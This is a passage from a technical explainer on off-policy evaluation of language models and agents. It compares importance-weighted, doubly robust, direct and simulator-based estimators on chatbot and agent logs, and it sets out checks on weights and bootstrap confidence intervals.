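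OTROPE's advantage depends on how it represents the text. The main experiments compressed each pair of embeddings from 2,048 numbers to 128. With 64, the error for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 0.010 to 0.076, barely better than PPI's 0.080, but the error for GPT-4 stayed at 0.049.

Xiang and colleagues also tried TF-IDF, a much simpler representation based on word counts. With TF-IDF and a majority vote of the five judges, DR had a lower error than OTROPE for GPT-4 (0.105 compared with 0.114). With the mixture-of-experts judge, which also takes the representation as input, switching to TF-IDF reduced the error for GPT-4 from 0.088 to 0.023 for DR and from 0.049 to 0.013 for OTROPE. Changing the representation reduced DR's error more than replacing DR with OTROPE had. An evaluator without the true win rate would not know which representation to choose.

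Classifier weights, ENIGMA, PPI and OTROPE all need responses from the target model, and people can also rate some of those responses directly. For GPT-4, averaging about 50 votes on its own responses would give roughly the same expected error as OTROPE achieved with 1,600 votes on Koala's responses.

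## How well do these estimators work on real language models, and how can failure be detected?

Researchers test an estimator by comparing its estimates with the true values of target models. Xu and colleagues' movie-review experiment and the tests of OTROPE used only a few target models. Landesberg and Narayan made a broader comparison, running 13 estimators on responses from five chatbots.

### Thirteen estimators and five chatbots

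Landesberg and Narayan began with 5,000 opening questions from Chatbot Arena and dropped 39 because they could not obtain reliable probabilities for them. Each chatbot answered the remaining 4,961:

- The logging model was Llama 3.3 70B, with an instruction to be a helpful assistant.
- A copy used the same model and instruction with a different random seed.
- A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, had the same instruction.
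- A "parallel universe" version of Llama 3.3 70B had to imagine different answers and pick the one that would most improve the user's life.
- An "unhelpful" version had instructions to confuse and mislead the user.

GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100. Each chatbot's average score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, served as its true value. The automatic judge was GPT-4.1 nano, which is about 16 times cheaper. Most of the estimators first calibrated the judge by fitting a curve that converts its score into an expected GPT-5 score, using GPT-5 scores for between 5% and 100% of the logging model's responses. Some versions also took response length into account.

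The table averages 1,250 runs per estimator, with samples of 500 to 5,000 prompts. The error column leaves out the unhelpful chatbot.

| Estimator | Pairs ranked correctly | Best chatbot identified | RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS | 38.3% | 8.7% | 0.160 |
| IPS with stabilized weights | 47.1% | 19.0% | 0.025 |
| DR with raw weights | 78.3% | 46.3% | 0.046 |
| DR with stabilized weights | 90.9% | 81.0% | 0.022 |
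| DR with stabilized weights and length | 94.1% | 87.7% | 0.026 |
| Direct method, uncalibrated judge | 90.9% | 79.6% | 0.083 |
| Direct method, calibrated judge | 91.8% | 84.1% | 0.022 |
| Direct method, calibrated judge and length | 94.4% | 89.5% | 0.026 |

Guessing would rank 50% of pairs correctly and identify the best chatbot 20% of the time. Four of the ten pairs include the unhelpful chatbot, so a method that recognized only that chatbot and guessed on the other six pairs would rank 70% correctly. The two methods that used only the log did worse than guessing on both measures.

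Calibrating the judge reduced the direct method's error by almost three quarters but barely improved its ranking. Adding response length as an input helped the ranking more, because automatic judges often give longer responses higher scores. With all the prompts and GPT-5 scores for 5% of them, the direct method ranked 99% of pairs correctly. The scoring cost about $4, compared with $55 to score everything with GPT-5.

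The direct method still overestimated the unhelpful chatbot's score by 0.31, because the judge was calibrated on another model's responses. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking for this by collecting 50 to 200 trusted scores for each target's own responses and testing whether the calibrated judge's average error is zero. The other three targets passed this test. In a separate coding experiment, where unit tests provided the true scores, GPT-4o-mini's scores for its own programs were still 0.065 too high after calibration.

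The near tie between DR and the direct method is weak evidence about DR in general. The correction here compared two versions of the calibrated judge, one fitted on all the GPT-5 scores and the other cross-fitted, rather than comparing the judge with trusted ratings. The two versions differ little, so DR with stabilized weights was almost the same as the direct method. The raw weights were probably large enough to turn even these small differences into serious errors.

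### The copy of the logging model

Because the copy gives every response the same probability as the logging model, all its importance weights should be 1, and its ESS should be 100% of the log. Landesberg and Narayan obtained the probabilities by re-scoring responses through Fireworks AI, the only hosting service they found that did this reliably.

| Target | ESS, raw weights | ESS, stabilized weights | Logged responses typical of the target |
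|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the logging model | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Parallel universe | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

The copy's ESS was only 26% of the log size. Because the copy overlaps perfectly with the logging model, the entire loss comes from scoring errors. If the logarithms of the weights were normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the ESS would be a fraction $e^{-\sigma^2}$ of the log size, so 26% corresponds to $\sigma \approx 1.16$. A typical weight would then be wrong by a factor of about three.

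The other targets kept less than 1%, equivalent to 20 to 35 of the 4,961 responses. Landesberg and Narayan could not cleanly separate the effects of scoring errors and poor overlap, but the copy allows a rough calculation. If the errors were equally large for every target and unrelated to the true weights, perfect scoring would multiply each ESS by 1/0.26, and the three targets would keep between 1.5% and 2.7%. On those assumptions, poor overlap was a larger problem than scoring errors.

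### Why stabilized weights looked healthy but failed

The stabilization method predicts each weight from the judge's score. It fits one non-decreasing curve and one non-increasing curve, then chooses the mixture of these curves and a constant weight of 1 that minimizes the variance of the estimate. Finally, it rescales the weights to average 1. The resulting ESS was at least 82% for every target, but the estimates ranked the chatbots no better than guessing.

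A likely explanation is that nearly equal weights return roughly the logging model's own average for every target. This is an inference from the published figures, not a finding that Landesberg and Narayan report, but a short calculation supports it. Let $\bar r$ be the plain average of the logged ratings and $s_r$ their standard deviation. For any self-normalized weights,

$$|\hat V - \bar r| \le s_r\sqrt{\frac{n}{\text{ESS}} - 1}$$

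The left side is the absolute value of the covariance between the ratings and the rescaled weights. It cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations, which are $s_r$ for the ratings and the square root for the rescaled weights. In the frozen-rice log with eight A's and two B's, the ESS is 5 and $s_r$ is 0.2, so the estimate can differ from the plain average by at most 0.2. The plain average is 0.50 and the estimate is 0.70, so the difference equals the bound.

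For the unhelpful chatbot, an ESS of 84.6% makes the square root 0.43. Ratings between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the estimate could differ from the logging model's average by at most about 0.21. The chatbot's true value was at least 0.27 below every other chatbot's, so no weights with that ESS could have given the right answer.

The small RMS error of stabilized IPS fits the same explanation. The error column excludes the unhelpful chatbot, and the remaining targets have values close to the logging model's. An estimator that reported the logging model's value for all of them would have a small error but could not rank them.

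### The coverage bound

Landesberg and Narayan offer a different explanation, which is that the logging model rarely writes the kind of response the target usually writes. Let $T$ be a set of responses, $\alpha$ the target's probability of giving a response in $T$, and $\beta$ the logging policy's probability of doing so. They prove that the standard error of an importance-weighted estimate is at least

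$$\frac{\sigma_T\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1 + \chi^2}$$

Here $\sigma_T$ is the smallest standard deviation of repeated ratings for any one response in $T$, and $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies distribute their responses within $T$, with zero meaning no difference. The proof uses only the variance from disagreement among raters. A response with weight $w$ and rating variance $\sigma^2$ contributes $w^2\sigma^2$ to the variance, and the sum of the squared weights over $T$, averaged under the logging policy, is $\alpha^2(1+\chi^2)/\beta$.

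To apply the bound, they score each response by its average negative log-probability per token under the target. They choose $T$ to include the 90% of the target's own responses with the lowest scores, so $\alpha = 0.9$. The share of logged responses that fall in $T$ estimates $\beta$, which they call target-typicality coverage. They recommend not relying on the log when coverage is below 70%, and only the copy met that threshold.

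The bound does not fully explain the results, for several reasons:

- The copy's coverage should have been 90%, because its own responses and the logged ones come from the same distribution. The measured 80% is another sign of inconsistent scoring.
- For the other three targets, $\alpha/\sqrt{\beta}$ is only 1.3 to 2.1, but the whole factor by which Landesberg and Narayan multiply the standard error is 24 to 61. Nearly all of it must come from $\chi^2$, which an evaluator has to estimate from the unreliable weights.
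- The proof assumes exact weights. Stabilized weights can give a smaller standard error than the bound because they no longer estimate the target's value.
- If raters always agree about a given response, $\sigma_T$ is zero and so is the bound. In the frozen-rice example raters always agree, yet IPS is very noisy.

Their simulation is clearer evidence that weighting can fail on long sequences even when the probabilities are exact. It generated sequences of 25 to 400 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000. When the policies differed by a medium or large amount, coverage fell from above 80% at 25 tokens to below 1% at 400, and the error of IPS rose from about 0.02 to about 0.5. The direct method's error stayed near 0.01. However, the simulated reward depended only on the first token, so weighting by that token alone would have avoided the problem. Evaluators of real text can seldom do this because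 they seldom know which part of a response determines its rating.

If a developer can choose how to collect the log, better coverage can improve accuracy far more than additional records. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, simulated a recommender system with 10,000 items and a target policy that chose among the ten best. A logging policy that chose among the ten items with the highest predicted rewards needed 1,000 records to match the accuracy that uniform random choice achieved with 100,000. Both estimates used plain IPS with known propensities. The risk of a concentrated log is that it contains no information about any item outside those ten that the target might choose.

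The chatbot study has other limits. It used one logging model and one scoring service, and all five chatbots were Llama models. It didn't test a mixed log, so it provides no evidence about balanced weights or estimated shares. GPT-5 and the cheaper judge are both OpenAI models, and they used the same written instructions to score responses. If they share mistakes, the direct method would look more accurate than it would against human ratings.

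### Agents that act over many steps

ADWM, the method that Liu and colleagues propose for agent logs of unknown origin, learns a simulator of the environment and lets the target agent act in it:

1. An encoder converts each observation, such as a web page, into 64 numbers.
2. Given the history and the agent's latest action, a diffusion model (which gradually turns random noise into data) generates the numbers for the next observation.
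3. An adapter converts those numbers into a form the target agent can read, and the agent chooses its next action.
4. The cycle repeats until another part of the model predicts that the run has ended. A reward model scores the run, and the estimate is an average over at least 32 runs.

The method also steers simulated observations toward those that make the target's later actions more likely. This can distort the simulation, because a real environment responds to an agent's actions but doesn't adjust to what the agent will prefer to do later. The underlying formula multiplies a run's probability under the log by the target's action probabilities, without dividing by the logging policy's action probabilities. For the frozen-rice prompt, this product would give A 73% of the time, instead of the target's 40%. In the simulator, the target chooses its own actions, so the distortion affects only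 the environment's replies. The adapter and the steering also require access to the target's internal computations, so the method can't be used with most closed models.

Liu and colleagues tested ADWM on question answering with a search tool, simulated science tasks, household tasks in a text game, and online shopping. The logs had 256 to 744 runs, and two of them mixed runs from three models. They made five versions of each target agent, which took random actions 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. They ran every version in the real environment and compared the true ranking with the estimated one. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely. The table covers six comparisons.

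| Method | Average rank correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWM | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| SNIPS | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Fitted Q evaluation, which predicts future reward | 0.10 | −0.21 | 0.82 |
| Direct method | −0.07 | −0.45 | 0.00 |
| DR | −0.15 | −0.90 | 0.40 |
| IPS | −0.61 | −0.90 | 0.21 |

The weights, which are ratios of the two policies' probabilities for a complete run, reached $e^{35}$, or about $10^{15}$. Some DR estimates were around $10^{20}$, although true scores lay between 0 and 1.

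The propensities were also wrong. The logging models always chose their most likely next token, so a model's true probability of its own output was 1, but the calculation used the ordinary token probabilities. The software also replaced invalid actions with valid ones. In one household run, the model wrote "go to garbagecan 1." and the software executed "go to cabinet 1". Re-scoring the recorded action gives the probability of something the model didn't write. These tests show that IPS and DR can fail badly on agent logs, but they didn't measure how well either estimator would do with correct propensities.

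ADWM's estimates were far from the true values, even when it ranked the versions well. One question-answering agent had a true score of 0.165 and an estimated score of 0.508. In a household test, the true success rate fell from 25% with no random actions to 0% with only random actions, while the estimate fell only from 0.792 to 0.778.

The ranking task was also easy. More random actions usually make an agent worse, so any formula that falls as the share of random actions rises would do well. Liu and colleagues found that the standard form of fitted Q evaluation scored about 0.9 on every comparison for this reason, and they changed the method to remove the effect. Five of the six comparisons had only five versions to rank, and on one household test, the correlation ranged from −0.50 to 1.00 across five repetitions. Liu and colleagues also found no consistent relation between how well the simulator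 predicted held-out data and how accurate its estimates were, so an evaluator can't use prediction error alone to decide whether to trust the simulator.

### Checks on the weights

An evaluator who doesn't know the true value can still run several checks on a weighted estimate.

| Check | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight close to 1 | Propensities that are too high or too low overall | Errors that cancel in the average |
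| Balance of prompt and response features | Errors related to the chosen features | Errors related to anything else |
| Effective sample size | Estimates that depend on a few records | Responses absent from the log |
| Weight tails | Weights too variable for an ordinary average | Responses absent from the log |
| Scoring a copy of the logging model | Inconsistent scoring | Errors shared by both probabilities |
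| Holding out a contributing model | Failure of the whole procedure | Problems specific to the new target |

Every check on the weights should use the raw weights. Self-normalization makes the average weight 1 whatever the propensities are, and stabilization can give almost any weights a high ESS. Landesberg and Narayan suggest a minimum ESS of 30% of the log size. Stabilized weights passed that test for every target, although even the copy's raw weights failed it.

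The **average weight** can equal 1 even when the propensities are wrong. In the earlier example with three responses, the true propensities of A and B were 0.64 and 0.16, but the analyst used 0.48 and 0.32. The ratios of true to assumed propensity are therefore 1.33 and 0.5. For a target that gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, the average weight is 0.6 × 1.33 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1, yet the estimate is 0.50 and the true value is 0.60. An average well below 1 can mean either that the assumed propensities are too high or that the log happens to lack responses with large weights.

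**Balance.** With correct weights, every feature $h$ of a prompt or response satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\bigl[w\,h(x,y)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\bigl[h(x,y)\bigr]$$

The average-weight check is the special case $h = 1$. In the example, the weighted share of A's in the log is 80%, but the target gives A only 60% of the time, so comparing the two shares would reveal the error. For real text, an evaluator could compare the weighted log with fresh responses from the target on length, language, refusals and the presence of code. If the target can no longer generate text, the evaluator can still check prompt features, since weighting should not change the mix of prompts. Checking only length and language would not reveal that the target gives unsafe advice more often.

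**Weight tails.** The share of the total weight that belongs to the largest record is a simple measure. A more formal one is the Hill index $\hat a$, computed from the $k$ largest weights $w_{(1)} \ge \dots \ge w_{(k)}$:

$$\frac{1}{\hat a} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{w_{(j)}}{w_{(k)}}$$

An index below 2 suggests that the weights have infinite variance, and one below 1 suggests an infinite mean. In the chatbot study, the index was 1.08 for the copy and between 0.13 and 0.56 for the other targets. True importance weights have a mean of 1 when there is overlap, so an index below 1 can't describe them correctly. Either the propensities are wrong or the log is too small to show how the tail ends.

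A copy of the logging model should have weights of 1, but this check misses any error shared by the numerator and denominator, because the error cancels. For example, the chatbots sampled at temperature 0.7, and Landesberg and Narayan treat the re-scored probabilities as exact because no cut-off was in use. That is correct only if the scoring service also applied the temperature. If it did not, the copy's weights would still be 1, but those of every other target would be distorted. To catch such errors, an evaluator can generate new responses with the logging model, save the probabilities during sampling, and compare them with the re-scored ones. This requires access to the same model version and settings.

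If a log has responses from several named models, the evaluator can test an estimator by removing one model's responses, estimating that model's value from the rest, and comparing the estimate with the average of the model's own ratings. The mixture probability must also exclude that model. The comparison tests the propensities, the reward model and the overlap together. Repeating it for every model in a pool of 17 gives 17 comparisons, which show how large the method's errors are and whether it ranks the models correctly.

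The evaluator should also compare the result with a trivial method that reports the log's plain average for every model. Stabilized IPS had a small RMS error in the chatbot study, but the trivial method might have too.

A held-out test can be too optimistic if the new target differs more from the pool than the held-out models do. The test is especially easy when the pool contains several versions of one model. Confounding also makes the test less reliable. If demanding users chose the held-out model, its ratings understate its value, so an accurate estimate would look wrong.

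### Confidence intervals with estimated propensities

An ordinary confidence interval treats the importance weights as known, so it reflects how much the weighted ratings vary but not how the estimated propensities would have changed with a different log.

The resulting interval can be too wide or too narrow. In the earlier log with 60 A's and 40 B's, the A's had an average rating of 0.7 and the target always gave A. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 0.082 with the estimated propensity of 0.6. But using the estimated propensity removes some chance variation, and accounting for that reduces the standard error to about 0.06.

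If the propensity comes instead from a separate log of 100 responses, its error adds to the variation in the ratings. The estimate's standard deviation is then about 0.118, but the ordinary formula gives about 0.095 on average.

A bootstrap can account for both effects if it repeats the propensity estimation:

1. Draw prompts from the log at random with replacement, keeping all the responses to a prompt together. If the propensities come from a separate log, resample that log too.
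2. Refit the propensity model on the new sample.
3. Recompute the weights and the estimate.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates.

When the analysis uses cross-fitting, all copies of a prompt must stay in the same part of the data. Otherwise the model would be fitted on some of the records it is supposed to predict.

Landesberg and Narayan tested this kind of refitting for the judge's calibration, not for propensities. With 1,000 prompts and 50 GPT-5 scores, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 21% of the time, because about 90% of the variance came from fitting the calibration. Refitting the calibration in 2,000 bootstrap samples and correcting for the judge's average error raised coverage to 95%. High coverage alone is not enough, though, since SNIPS intervals in the main comparison contained the true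 value 98% of the time because they were extremely wide.

Refitting a language model thousands of times is usually impractical. An evaluator can more easily refit only a temperature, each model's share of a pool, or a small classifier on fixed embeddings, but the resulting interval leaves out uncertainty about everything that stays fixed.

A bootstrap also cannot correct a modeling error that is repeated in every sample. In the earlier two-model example, wrong shares gave an estimate of 0.74 instead of 0.5. With 20,000 responses, a bootstrap that kept those wrong shares would give an interval of about 0.734 to 0.746. Refitting the shares in each sample would remove the bias.

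Resampling also cannot supply responses that the log lacks. If all ten responses in a frozen-rice log are A, every bootstrap sample contains only A's. The SNIPS estimate is 0.40 each time, so the interval has zero width, although the true value is 0.70.
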